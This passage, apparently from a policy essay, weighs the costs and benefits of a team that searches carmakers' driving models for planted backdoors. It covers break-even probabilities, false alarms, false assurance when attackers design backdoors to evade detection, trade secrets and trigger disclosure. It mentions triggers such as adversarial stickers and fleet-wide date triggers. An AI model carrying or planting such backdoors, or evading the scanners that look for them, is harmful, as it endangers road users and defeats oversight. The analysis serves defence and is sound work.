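A 30% success rate could mean that the team finds 60% of flaws like those in its exercises and that half of real attempts involve such flaws. The $5 million cost would pay for 15 specialists at $250,000 each, plus $1.25 million for computers and outside help. As a rough comparison, the competitions on real cars cost about $51,000 in vehicle rentals and more than $340,000 in rewards, and took 98 person-months to run and analyse. At an assumed $10,000 per person-month, the total comes to about $1.4 million, excluding the competitors' time.

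| Change to the example | Yearly chance needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 0.33% |
| Programme costs $1 million | 0.07% |
| Programme costs $10 million | 0.67% |
| Programme stops 10% of attempts | 1% |
| Programme stops 60% of attempts | 0.17% |
| Loss of $500 million | 3.3% |
| Loss of $50 billion | 0.03% |
| Cost of $10 million, 10% stopped and a loss of $500 million | 20% |

Doubling the cost doubles the break-even chance, and doubling either the loss or the share stopped halves it. The loss probably matters most because it is the least certain. A sticker that causes one crash might cost a carmaker millions, while a date trigger that acts across a fleet might cost billions. The loss also has to be averaged over all attempts, including those that would fail anyway. If only one in ten would have caused the $5 billion loss, the average is $500 million and the break-even chance rises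 to 3.3%.

False alarms add to the cost. A scanner that wrongly flags 6% of clean models would flag about three out of 50 in a year. If each false alarm cost $200,000 to investigate, the break-even chance would rise to about 0.37%. An emergency brake that prevented 60% of the loss would have a larger effect, raising the break-even chance to 0.83%.

Past experience can't show whether the real chance is above or below these thresholds. Suppose 30 companies had each developed driving software for ten years, or 300 company-years in total, without an attempt. By the same rule as for clean test miles, that record would be consistent with any yearly chance below about 1%, including 0.33%. Nobody can be sure there have been no attempts, because a dormant flaw may go unnoticed.

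The answer may also differ for the carmaker and the public. If the carmaker would bear only $1 billion of the $5 billion loss, the programme saves the company money only when the yearly chance exceeds 1.67%. Between 0.33% and 1.67%, the programme is worth its cost for society but not for the company, so there is a case for requiring or subsidising it. Small developers could share one team, which would lower each one's cost but give that team access to several companies' models.

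### False assurance, trade secrets and disclosure

A clean result may make engineers too confident. Suppose one model in a thousand has a backdoor and the team detects 60% of backdoors. After a clean search, the chance that a model has one falls only to about one in 2,500. If an attacker designed the backdoor to evade the team's methods, a clean search may provide no reassurance. The team should report its measured detection rate and the kinds of flaws it tested with every clean result.

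Certification of ordinary software similarly doesn't guarantee that it has no vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *The automotive software vulnerabilities hiding in your dashboard* (2026) describes a scan that found 56 known vulnerabilities in a version of QNX Neutrino, an operating system with a respected security certification. Many of these may be impossible to exploit in a real car, and the certification process still improves the code.

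Carmakers will also be reluctant to share their models. They treat even the names of the operating systems in their cars as trade secrets, which made the systems hard to identify for the scan. A model's weights are much more valuable, and a thief could use them to design adversarial stickers.

This is a good reason to control access but not to refuse a search. The team could work on the carmaker's computers and take nothing away. Outside specialists could also submit their scanning software for the carmaker to run, as TrojAI's teams did with NIST, and receive only the results, although they might need to see more of the model to investigate an alarm. The competitions in China used non-disclosure agreements, and the researchers did not publish which car brands and models had particular vulnerabilities. Members of the search team become insiders, so the rules on approvals and access records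 have to apply to them too.

If the team finds a real backdoor, publishing the trigger immediately would let anyone use it before the carmaker could update its cars. The competitions' organisers reported confirmed vulnerabilities to manufacturers before any public release. But reporting to the manufacturer first fails if the manufacturer planted the flaw, as Volkswagen did, or if other carmakers use the same supplier's model and nobody warns them.

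A better rule would require the team to tell the safety regulator and every affected carmaker in confidence as soon as it confirms a backdoor. The team could publish the trigger once the cars are fixed, or earlier if someone has begun to use it. Publishing the overall detection rate from exercises helps buyers compare programmes, but publishing a detailed list of the flaws the team missed would show attackers what to plant.
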